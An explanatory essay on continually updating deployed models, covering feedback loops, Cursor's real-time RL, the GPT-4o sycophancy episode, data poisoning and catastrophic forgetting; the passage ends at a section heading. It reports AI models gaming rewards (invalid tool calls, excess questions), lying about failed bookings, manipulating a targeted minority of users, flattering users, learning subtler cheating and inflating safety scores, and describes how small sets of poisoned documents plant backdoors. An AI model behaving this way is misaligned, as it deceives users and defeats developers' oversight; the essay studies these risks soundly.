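The constant ε is the most the data can move when the weights move by one unit. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

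Both outcomes can occur in a model with one parameter. Suppose θ is a prediction of some quantity, the loss is the squared error, and deploying θ moves the quantity's average to 1 + εθ. The average minimizes the squared error, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

| Round of retraining | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
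| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction approaches 2, which is stable because deploying 2 moves the average to 2. With ε = 1.2, the stable prediction is −5, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. With ε = 1, the average is always one more than the prediction, so no prediction is stable.

Online updating usually takes small gradient steps instead of retraining fully, but this only slows the divergence. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the new average, the prediction for ε = 1.2 reaches about 1.1 after ten updates and 31 after 100. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) also finds that gradient steps can fail to converge under the same kind of response.

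Small updates do help when people respond in the opposite direction to a prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road with a forecast traffic jam. If deploying θ moves the average to 1 − 1.2θ, full retraining takes θ from 1 to −0.2, then 1.24, then −0.49, overshooting further each time. Updates that cover a tenth of the distance to the new average settle near 0.45. Gradual updating can prevent this overshooting, but it cannot stop a self-fulfilling prediction that keeps growing.

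Large neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions because their loss is not convex. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any condition fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses, but under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

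### Cutoffs, and why stable is not the same as good

Many organisations act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and that pupils who get help always graduate while the others never do. If the model predicts 0% for every pupil, they all get help and graduate, so retraining on these results raises the prediction to 100%. Nobody then gets help or graduates, so retraining returns the prediction to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever. Real effects are smaller, but Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that pupils' chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff.

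Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can reach stability by using several models, no matter how people respond to them. The developer runs any learner whose average regret shrinks toward zero, keeps all the models it produces and picks one at random for each decision. On the resulting data, no single model would outperform this random mix by more than the learner's average regret.

In the school example, the learner could predict the average of all outcomes so far instead of only the latest ones. Its predictions then settle around 50%, and about half the pupils get help. This is the same averaging strategy as in Orabona's guessing game, so it meets the condition on regret. It doesn't require stored data, because the learner can keep a running average by moving its prediction 1/t of the way toward the t-th outcome.

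However, a stable model does not always lead to good results. The school's stable mixture leaves about half the pupils without help, and they fail. If the model instead predicted failure for everyone, every pupil would get help and graduate, even though every prediction would be wrong.

Stable predictions can also be inaccurate. Suppose that ε is 1.2 in the one-number example and the developer allows only predictions between −10 and 10. Retraining from zero raises the prediction to 10, where it stays. The average is then 13, so 10 is the best allowed prediction for those data, but if the prediction had been −5, the average would also have been −5. The example of the car in the ravine showed the same weakness in standard regret bounds.

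Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model, any stable model is close to the model that does best on the data it produces itself. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is.

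Another approach is to plan for people's reactions. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) studies learners that gradually steer people's behaviour toward a state with low loss. Over T rounds, such a learner's regret relative to the best fixed state grows only as √T if the learner knows how people respond and can always move their behaviour a little in any direction. Few developers know this much about their users, and many users would object to being steered.

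### When a model makes its users easier to predict

A model might also steer its users without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system for predicting clicks can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. An ordinary gradient step does not reward the second method, because it uses only the loss on the current data and ignores how the model's output will affect users later.

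A simple test can show whether a training method rewards a learner for making its future data easier to predict. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. A learner could therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later. Learners trained by gradient descent almost never did this.

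Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, large populations often learned to make the sacrifice. Selection depends on results over time, so it can favour a learner that has made its own task easier, even if no learner plans to.

They then trained a small neural network to recommend news to simulated users. At each step, a user arrived, the network chose the topic of the top article, and the user clicked on an article. Seeing a topic increased the user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return, so some drift was certain under any training method.

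With 20 networks and a round of selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Selection increased drift only among networks with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, it produced less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that networks have to predict fairly well before selection can favour those that change their users.

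Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The simulation is simplified, and the drift is built into it. But a developer who tries several checkpoints on live users and keeps the one with the best results is also selecting on outcomes over time. The longer each trial lasts, the more a checkpoint can improve its results by changing its users.

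### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding tool, the commercial product closest to online updating, learns from its users' reactions. Its model, Composer, reads files, edits code and runs commands for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process that Cursor was using in 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
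2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new checkpoint, partly on a private benchmark of coding tasks, and deploys it if it finds no significant decline.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The training signal is a score, not a label.

The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning they come from the version of the model that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. This is consistent with the collapse that Fallah and colleagues saw when they reused old conversations too often. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

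Cursor measured the results in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares them. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains look real but modest, though Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and do not specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

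Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while an invalid call avoids any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

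In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of attempting risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. This was harder to correct because such questions are often useful. But the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of edits stabilised.

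### Do real users expose gamed rewards?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can target a flaw at any step from collecting the data to calculating the reward. But they argue that cheating is also easier to detect, because real users have work to finish and will notice it, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempt to game the reward therefore helps developers find a flaw to fix.

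This is Cursor's account of its own product, and its two examples only partly support the claim. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have complained, but Cursor's training system was discarding those examples. Cursor discovered the excess of questions through monitoring.

Simulated training also reveals more problems than the comparison implies. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), staff watching a later model train in simulated coding sessions noticed that it had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. They added rewards to correct such habits. In both kinds of training, someone had to look at the model's behaviour as well as its score to find the problems.

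The claim also assumes that users can tell when something has gone wrong. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Until then, the flawed code counts as an edit that the user kept. Cursor expects future versions to work on longer tasks, which would let users judge a finished result but also delay the feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied whether a model trained on user feedback learns to deceive or manipulate users who can't tell or don't mind. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted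 it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the behavior in users who rewarded it for doing so.

The most worrying result came from a version of this second task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and behaved properly with everyone else. An A/B test would probably have missed the problem, since 98% of users would have seen little change and the other 2% would have been more satisfied. The models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often barely changed either. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach manipulation, but not how often it would in practice.

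Supervised training has the same weakness if people's preferences decide which answers count as correct. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a Stanford experiment in which language models wrote competing texts for a simulated audience. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning texts, sometimes along with the audience's reasons.

| Task | Gain in performance | Increase in misleading content |
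|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14% (deceptive claims) |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% (disinformation) |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% (disinformation) |

The models had instructions to keep to the facts. The source of the label seems to matter more here than the training method. The bank's model cannot easily influence whether cardholders dispute a payment, but a model rated by its users can raise its ratings by making them feel better about an answer without improving it.

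### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a major product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released separate versions rather than updating the model continuously, but it did train on users' reactions. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. In particular, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy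 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, mainly in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

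The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B test results are good.

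The episode partly supports Cursor's claim, because wider use exposed the problem within days. But the reactions OpenAI had measured beforehand favoured the sycophantic model, and a system that trained automatically on such reactions would have reinforced the sycophancy.

OpenAI also had an earlier version to return to. If it had produced a new checkpoint every five hours, there would have been about 19 between the start of the release and the start of its withdrawal four days later. If the behaviour had grown a little with each one, OpenAI would have had to work out which was the last acceptable version.

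### Penalties can teach subtler cheating

When a model games its reward, developers can penalise the cheating, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. In lectures that the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarised in November 2026, Christiano warned that this sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Suppose that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, an undetected cheat earns 1, and a detected cheat earns −1. If the developer detects a crude cheat 90% of the time, it earns −0.8 on average, so training will remove it. But a subtle cheat with a 10% chance of detection earns 0.8 on average, more than an honest attempt. Honest attempts earn more on average only if the developer detects more than a quarter of the subtle cheats.

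Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which would have misled a developer who relied on them.

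Developers have nevertheless reduced the cheating that tests can detect. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from the security company Gray Swan, which had tested AI agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models did so in at least 10%. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that repaired rewards and better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is likely to be enough for superintelligence.

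How far the habit spreads is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks with badly flawed scoring. The model cheated on many graded tasks but still refused harmful requests from ordinary users. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This is encouraging for models that learn to cheat in a laboratory, but it may be less so for a model that trains on live ratings, because any of its conversations might be graded.

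### Hostile data

If anyone can contribute training data by using a product, attackers can too. A well-known early example is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the messages repeated what users had told it to say, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour Tay had learned.

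Later research has studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model some unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed was about the same for every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

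A product's popularity may therefore offer little protection when its model is updated online. At a service that trains on a million conversations a day, an attacker who needed to supply 1% of the data would have to poison 10,000 of one day's conversations. If about 250 are enough whatever the total, the attacker needs only 0.025% of them, and that share shrinks as the service grows.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples. In one experiment, the unwanted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses to the backdoor's cue after training on the poisoned examples alone, and in about 72% with clean data added. In another, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned responses to the cue from 6.7% to 15.7%, while responses without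 the cue stayed about as safe as before.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains both the task and the cue, the data doesn't show which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the cue indicate that the behaviour goes with the cue. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated data weakened it.

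A developer who checks each day's data by training a test model on that data alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by combining it with clean data from other days. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training, so it is uncertain whether the effect is as strong when the two arrive in separate updates.

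## Forgetting what the new data do not contain

Even accurate data from honest sources can damage a model through what they leave out. Suppose the imaginary bank trains its fraud model every night on the latest labelled payments. For most of the year these include almost no Christmas shopping, so the training won't correct the model if its answers about such payments drift. By December, catastrophic forgetting may have removed an ability the model had a year earlier.

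### How one correction changes another answer

Two examples and a model with two weights are enough to show the mechanism. The model multiplies each of the two numbers in an input by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it correctly outputs 1 for an old input, (1, 0). For a new input, (0.6, 0.8), the right answer is 0, but the model outputs 0.6.

Each gradient step on the new example moves the weights along the direction of the new input. Training therefore ends at the nearest weights that fit it:

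(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The answer to the new input is now 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, as required, but the answer to the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

The model had enough capacity for both examples, since the weights (1, −0.75) fit them exactly. But the loss on the new example is zero both at these weights and at the weights the update reached, so training on that example alone does not favor the weights that fit both.

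The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Here the new answer moved by −0.6 and the overlap (the dot product of the inputs) is 0.6, so the old answer moved by −0.36. Inputs at right angles would not have affected each other. In a neural network, a small gradient step changes an old answer by approximately

Δf(x_old) ≈ −η · ∇f(x_old) · ∇ℓ(x_new)

where ∇f(x_old) is the slope of the old answer with respect to the weights and ∇ℓ(x_new) is the slope of the new loss. Networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so this product is rarely zero.

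Forgetting can worsen quickly as a model learns more tasks. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a robot that was trained on other tasks after learning the four steps of making a steak sandwich. After one more task, it skipped the steak and handled only the bread. After three, it dropped the bread off the plate, and after four it completed none of the steps. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a small network learned six image tasks in turn, with one pass through the data for each. Forgetting rose sharply with the amount of data per task before levelling off, so more new labels can make the problem worse.

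The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, which *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) defines as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of all training. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on one of two earlier tasks and from 85% to 80% on the other, backward transfer is −12.5 points.

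Hou and colleagues cite a finding by Zheng and colleagues that some of the measured drop in language models' accuracy is "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. They report that freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevents this. They also cite evidence of broader damage in models with 1 to 7 billion weights, where repeated instruction tuning reduced domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models forgot more.

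### The cost of retraining on everything

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to retrain on all the old and new data together. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats minimizing the total loss over all tasks as the goal, and methods that need fewer resources as ways to approximate it.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of old data and receives 10 billion new ones a day. Retraining on all the data every day would mean processing 10.01 trillion tokens on the first day, 10.02 trillion on the second, and so on. The developer could instead train each day on the new tokens plus enough old ones to make up 5% of the mix.

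| Method | Tokens processed in a year |
|---|---|
| Full retraining every day | about 4,300 trillion |
| Full retraining every month | about 144 trillion |
| Daily updates with 5% old data | about 3.8 trillion |

For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Daily updating would therefore take less than a thousandth of the compute of daily retraining, and even ten passes over the new data would take less than a hundredth. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on a research seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues say that retraining from scratch as new data arrive is unsustainable.

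Some developers could not retrain on all the old data even with unlimited computing power, because they lack some or all of it. Privacy rules or a promise to customers may require a hospital or a bank to delete personal records. A company that fine-tunes another developer's open model usually never had the original training data.

Factories have a similar problem with sensor readings. Manufacturers often cannot store past readings because of their volume, data governance rules and the limits of their computer systems, according to Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026). Their study used data from the engineering company Bosch and followed up on *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*.

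Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration changed the data, but the earlier ones stayed in production, so the model had to predict maintenance needs for all of them. Methods designed to prevent forgetting gave better predictions than the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning, online learning methods and a separate model for each configuration. They also reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. That reduction is relative to those alternatives, so it does not show how close the methods came to a model retrained on all five years of data.

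### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into training on the new data. If a share r of each batch is old, the loss becomes

L(θ) = (1 − r) · L_new(θ) + r · L_old(θ)

In the two-weight model, suppose training alternates between fitting the new example and the old one. Immediately after each fit to the new example, the model's answer on the old example is 0.64, then 0.87, then 0.95, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). Replay works here because it supplies the information the new example lacks.

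The classic large-scale demonstration is a 2024 recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues for continued pretraining, which means training a finished language model on a large new body of text. Pretraining normally ends with a very small step size (or learning rate), at which a model would absorb new text slowly, so the recipe raises the step size again (rewarming) and then gradually lowers it. Larger steps also disturb more of what the model learned before, so the recipe mixes in a small share of the old text. This recipe produced the near-zero loss of performance on old text that Hou and colleagues reported for models with up to 10 billion weights.

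That recipe was for large bodies of text, not a stream of corrections to a deployed model. A developer who updates nightly cannot simply repeat the schedule each time, because each rewarming would disturb the model again.

Stored labels can also go out of date. If the replay buffer contains 20 examples with last year's officeholder and the new data contain 80 with the current one, the model minimizes its average loss by giving the old name a probability of 20%. Replaying the old examples more often would increase this error. A labelled example goes out of date only when the right answer changes, whereas the conversations that Fallah and colleagues reused went out of date when the model changed.

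When the correct answer to a question has changed, the model should forget the old one. A developer who uses replay therefore has to remove or relabel outdated examples, which requires knowing which answers have changed. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei et al., 2026) challenges the common assumption in this field that a learner should retain everything.

When developers cannot keep old data, they can try to regenerate them, either by training a separate generator or by recovering approximate training examples from the network itself. Janetzky and colleagues developed ReCL to do the latter. Training pushes some kinds of network toward weights that are nearly a weighted sum of the gradients on the training examples. ReCL therefore starts with random inputs and adjusts them until a weighted sum of their gradients closely matches the network's actual weights. It then mixes the recovered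 examples into the new training data. ReCL improved several existing methods on standard image datasets, but its theory covers only networks without certain common components, such as bias terms.

ReCL also raises a privacy concern. Its first step adapts an attack that extracts training data from a model, so deleting the stored records does not guarantee that nobody can recover them.

### Elastic weight consolidation

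Instead of keeping examples, a developer can protect the weights that mattered for them. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which, as IBM recounts, DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

The penalty grows as each weight θ_i moves away from its old value. F_i, the weight's importance, estimates how sensitive the old answers are to that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. To calculate F_i, the developer squares the slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, then averages the result over old examples.

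In the two-weight model, the answer to the old input (1, 0) depends only on the first weight, so the importances are 1 and 0. EWC then holds the first weight at 1 and lets the second change freely, so training ends at (1, −0.75).

EWC fails if the two inputs switch roles. Suppose the old input is (0.6, 0.8) with answer 1, the old weights are (0.6, 0.8), and the new input is (1, 0) with answer 0. The weights (0, 1.25) would fit both examples, with the rise in the second weight compensating for the fall in the first. But EWC penalises changes to each weight separately, so raising the second weight only adds to the penalty. If the model fits the new example, the first weight falls to 0, the second stays at 0.8, and the old answer drops to 0.64, the same as without EWC. A stronger penalty only stops the model from learning the new example.

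Recording how every pair of weights interacts would solve this, but a model with 7 billion weights has about 25 billion billion pairs. Ordinary EWC stores only two numbers per weight, the old value and the importance, or 14 billion in total. It adds no delay when the model is in use. But the developer has to calculate the importances while the old data are still available, and as more weights become important, fewer can change freely to fit new data.

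Gradient projection, a related family of methods, removes the part of each gradient step that would change the old answers. In the original example, this blocks movement along (1, 0) and again leads to (1, −0.75). It also handles the reversed example, because it protects directions rather than single weights. But the developer has to store those directions, and each new task adds more.

### Adapters and sparse memory layers

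A low-rank adapter (LoRA) corrects a frozen matrix of weights W by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

Fallah and colleagues cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, as evidence that adapters can reduce forgetting. As the title indicates, adapters also learn less. An adapter restricts what training can change, but the changes it allows can still affect old answers. In the two-weight model, the update that caused the forgetting was a multiple of a single input, so it already had the lowest possible rank.

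Adapters protect old abilities completely only when the developer can switch them off. The bank could train one adapter for each country and leave the base model untouched. But it would have to choose the right adapter for every payment, and a wrong choice would bring back the errors that the right one had corrected. Choosing by country is easy, but choosing for a chatbot is hard because a single request may involve tax law, Portuguese and spreadsheet formulas. Adapters also accumulate, and at 0.8% each, a year of nightly adapters would take up nearly three times as much space as the matrices they correct.

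Sparse memory layers allow a finer separation between the parameters an update changes and those it leaves alone. Such a layer has many slots, each holding a set of trainable numbers, and the network uses only a few slots for any one input. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* lists among the methods for restricting updates, changes only slots that the new data use.

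As in the two-weight model, forgetting depends on overlap. Suppose a layer has a million slots, an old fact depends on 100 of them and an update changes 500. If the slots were chosen at random, the two sets would share 0.05 slots on average, and about 95% of old facts would be unaffected. In real networks, however, related facts tend to share slots, so an update about one company's chief executive is more likely to disturb facts about that company than facts about chemistry. Some slots may also serve general purposes, and changing one of those could do widespread damage. The method therefore works best if the developer can identify slots that the new data use heavily and other data rarely use. It also requires a model with memory layers, which most existing models lack.

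### Distillation from the old model

The previous checkpoint is itself a record of the old behaviour. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the model as it was before the update:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α · average over x of KL(p_old(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant α sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. The teacher produces an answer for any input x, so the developer needs old inputs but not their labels.

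Learning without Forgetting, an early version of this method, did not need old inputs either, because it compared the two models' outputs on the new data. But if new and old inputs have little in common, matching outputs on the new ones may not preserve outputs on the old ones. In the two-weight model, with only the new example to compare, the method would only oppose the correction, pulling the answer back toward 0.6.

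In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) tested distillation with old inputs on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned five subjects in turn, including logic, maths and code, each from a separate expert model. During each stage, it also practised on prompts from earlier subjects, with its own previous version as the teacher. Qiu measured the results on 14 benchmarks and compared them with those from joint training, in which the model learned from all five experts at once.

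Without protection against forgetting, the model finished 6.2 points below a jointly trained model. Replay recovered 3.8 of these points when the earlier subjects shared a fixed number of replay steps per stage, and 5.8 when each earlier subject had seven steps. A final recovery stage that used saved checkpoints from every stage as teachers recovered 5.9, so keeping only the latest checkpoint worked about as well as keeping them all.

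The more generous replay lowered scores on the newest subject, and the number of replay steps grew with the square of the number of stages. Five stages required 70 steps. If the bank treated each night of a year as a separate stage, the same rule would require about 465,000. A developer would have to group old examples together or give each group less practice over time, and Qiu's result with the shared budget suggests that this would increase forgetting.

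Distillation can also repair damage afterwards. In an experiment that Qiu describes, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents cut its score on an instruction-following test from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model, using prompts unrelated to the documents, raised the score to 83. But distillation transfers the earlier model's mistakes as well as its abilities. If that model names last year's officeholder, distillation on that question will restore the outdated answer.

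### Why on-policy data cause less forgetting

The choice of new training data also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Supervised training used answers from outside sources, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, scored for correctness.

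Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and supervised training at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests, which for the language model covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Scores on these tests stayed almost the same as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task. Supervised training reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting, and in maths even small gains came with a sharp drop in the unrelated test scores.

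To find out why, they built a toy version with images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, but it could answer with any digit of the right kind, so an image of a 4 could count as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured how much the network forgot about recognising clothing, which it had also learned earlier. The best predictor was

average over new inputs x of KL(π_0(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

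where π_0 is the original model and π the updated one. In other words, forgetting depended on how much the model's outputs had changed on the new task. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy version and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor. Even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted each change by its importance for the old task, much as EWC does, it explained only 58% in the toy version.

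A question with several acceptable answers shows why on-policy data help. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 10% and C 30%, and that A and B are both correct. If the model samples its own answers and trains on the correct ones, the target distribution is 86% A and 14% B, which keeps their original ratio. If an outside labeller always writes B, the target is 100% B. Both targets contain only correct answers, but the divergence from the original model, KL(new ‖ old), is 0.36 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

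Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first kind of target is always the closest fully accurate one, and that under certain conditions reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully accurate model available. Their proof uses KL in the opposite direction from the predictor above, but in the toy version that direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

Another possible explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less is that it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four training methods on the science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own right answers forgot as little as full reinforcement learning. Forgetting was about as high as in supervised training when a method used both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The source of the answers seems to matter more than whether wrong ones are included.

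But on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car in four layouts in sequence. Agents trained with PPO, a standard on-policy method, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking after moving on to diagonal spaces. Agents trained with SAC, which learns from a buffer of past experience, kept the skill as long as the buffer held enough old samples. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on each layout and did not start from a large pretrained model, so the results do not contradict *RL's Razor*. They do show that starting close to the old behaviour gives little protection if training on a different task continues long enough.

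### Better labels for supervised updating

*RL's Razor* gives evidence against the usual form of supervised updating, but not against training on labels in general. In its toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which completely accurate labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's results.

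When a task has many acceptable answers, a developer should therefore choose labels close to what the model already produces. For a coding assistant, the developer could sample several solutions from the current model and train on one that passes the tests, instead of one an engineer wrote in a different style. If all the samples fail, the engineer could make the smallest edit that fixes one of them. Such edits follow the same principle as the calculated labels, but nobody has shown that they work as well. SDFT applies this principle through the loss, by pulling the model toward its own earlier outputs.

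This advice is less useful for the corrections that matter most in online updating. A payment is either fraudulent or legitimate, and an office has one holder, so the developer cannot choose a label closer to what the model already outputs. When a fact changes, the model's answer has to change substantially.

On-policy sampling also fails if the model almost never produces the right answer. If the probability of that answer is 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 10,000 samples on average to find it once, whereas a label supplies it immediately. Supervised updating therefore has the greatest advantage when the right answer is very unlikely under the current model. Those corrections also change the model most, so they probably need replay or distillation as well.

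The KL measurement could still serve as a warning. A developer can calculate it from just the new inputs and the two checkpoints, without any old data, and stop an update that changes the outputs more than expected. But it does not show which abilities have suffered, and for the language models it left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models of moderate size, and they do not know why a change on the new task damages performance on others.

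### What replay cannot protect

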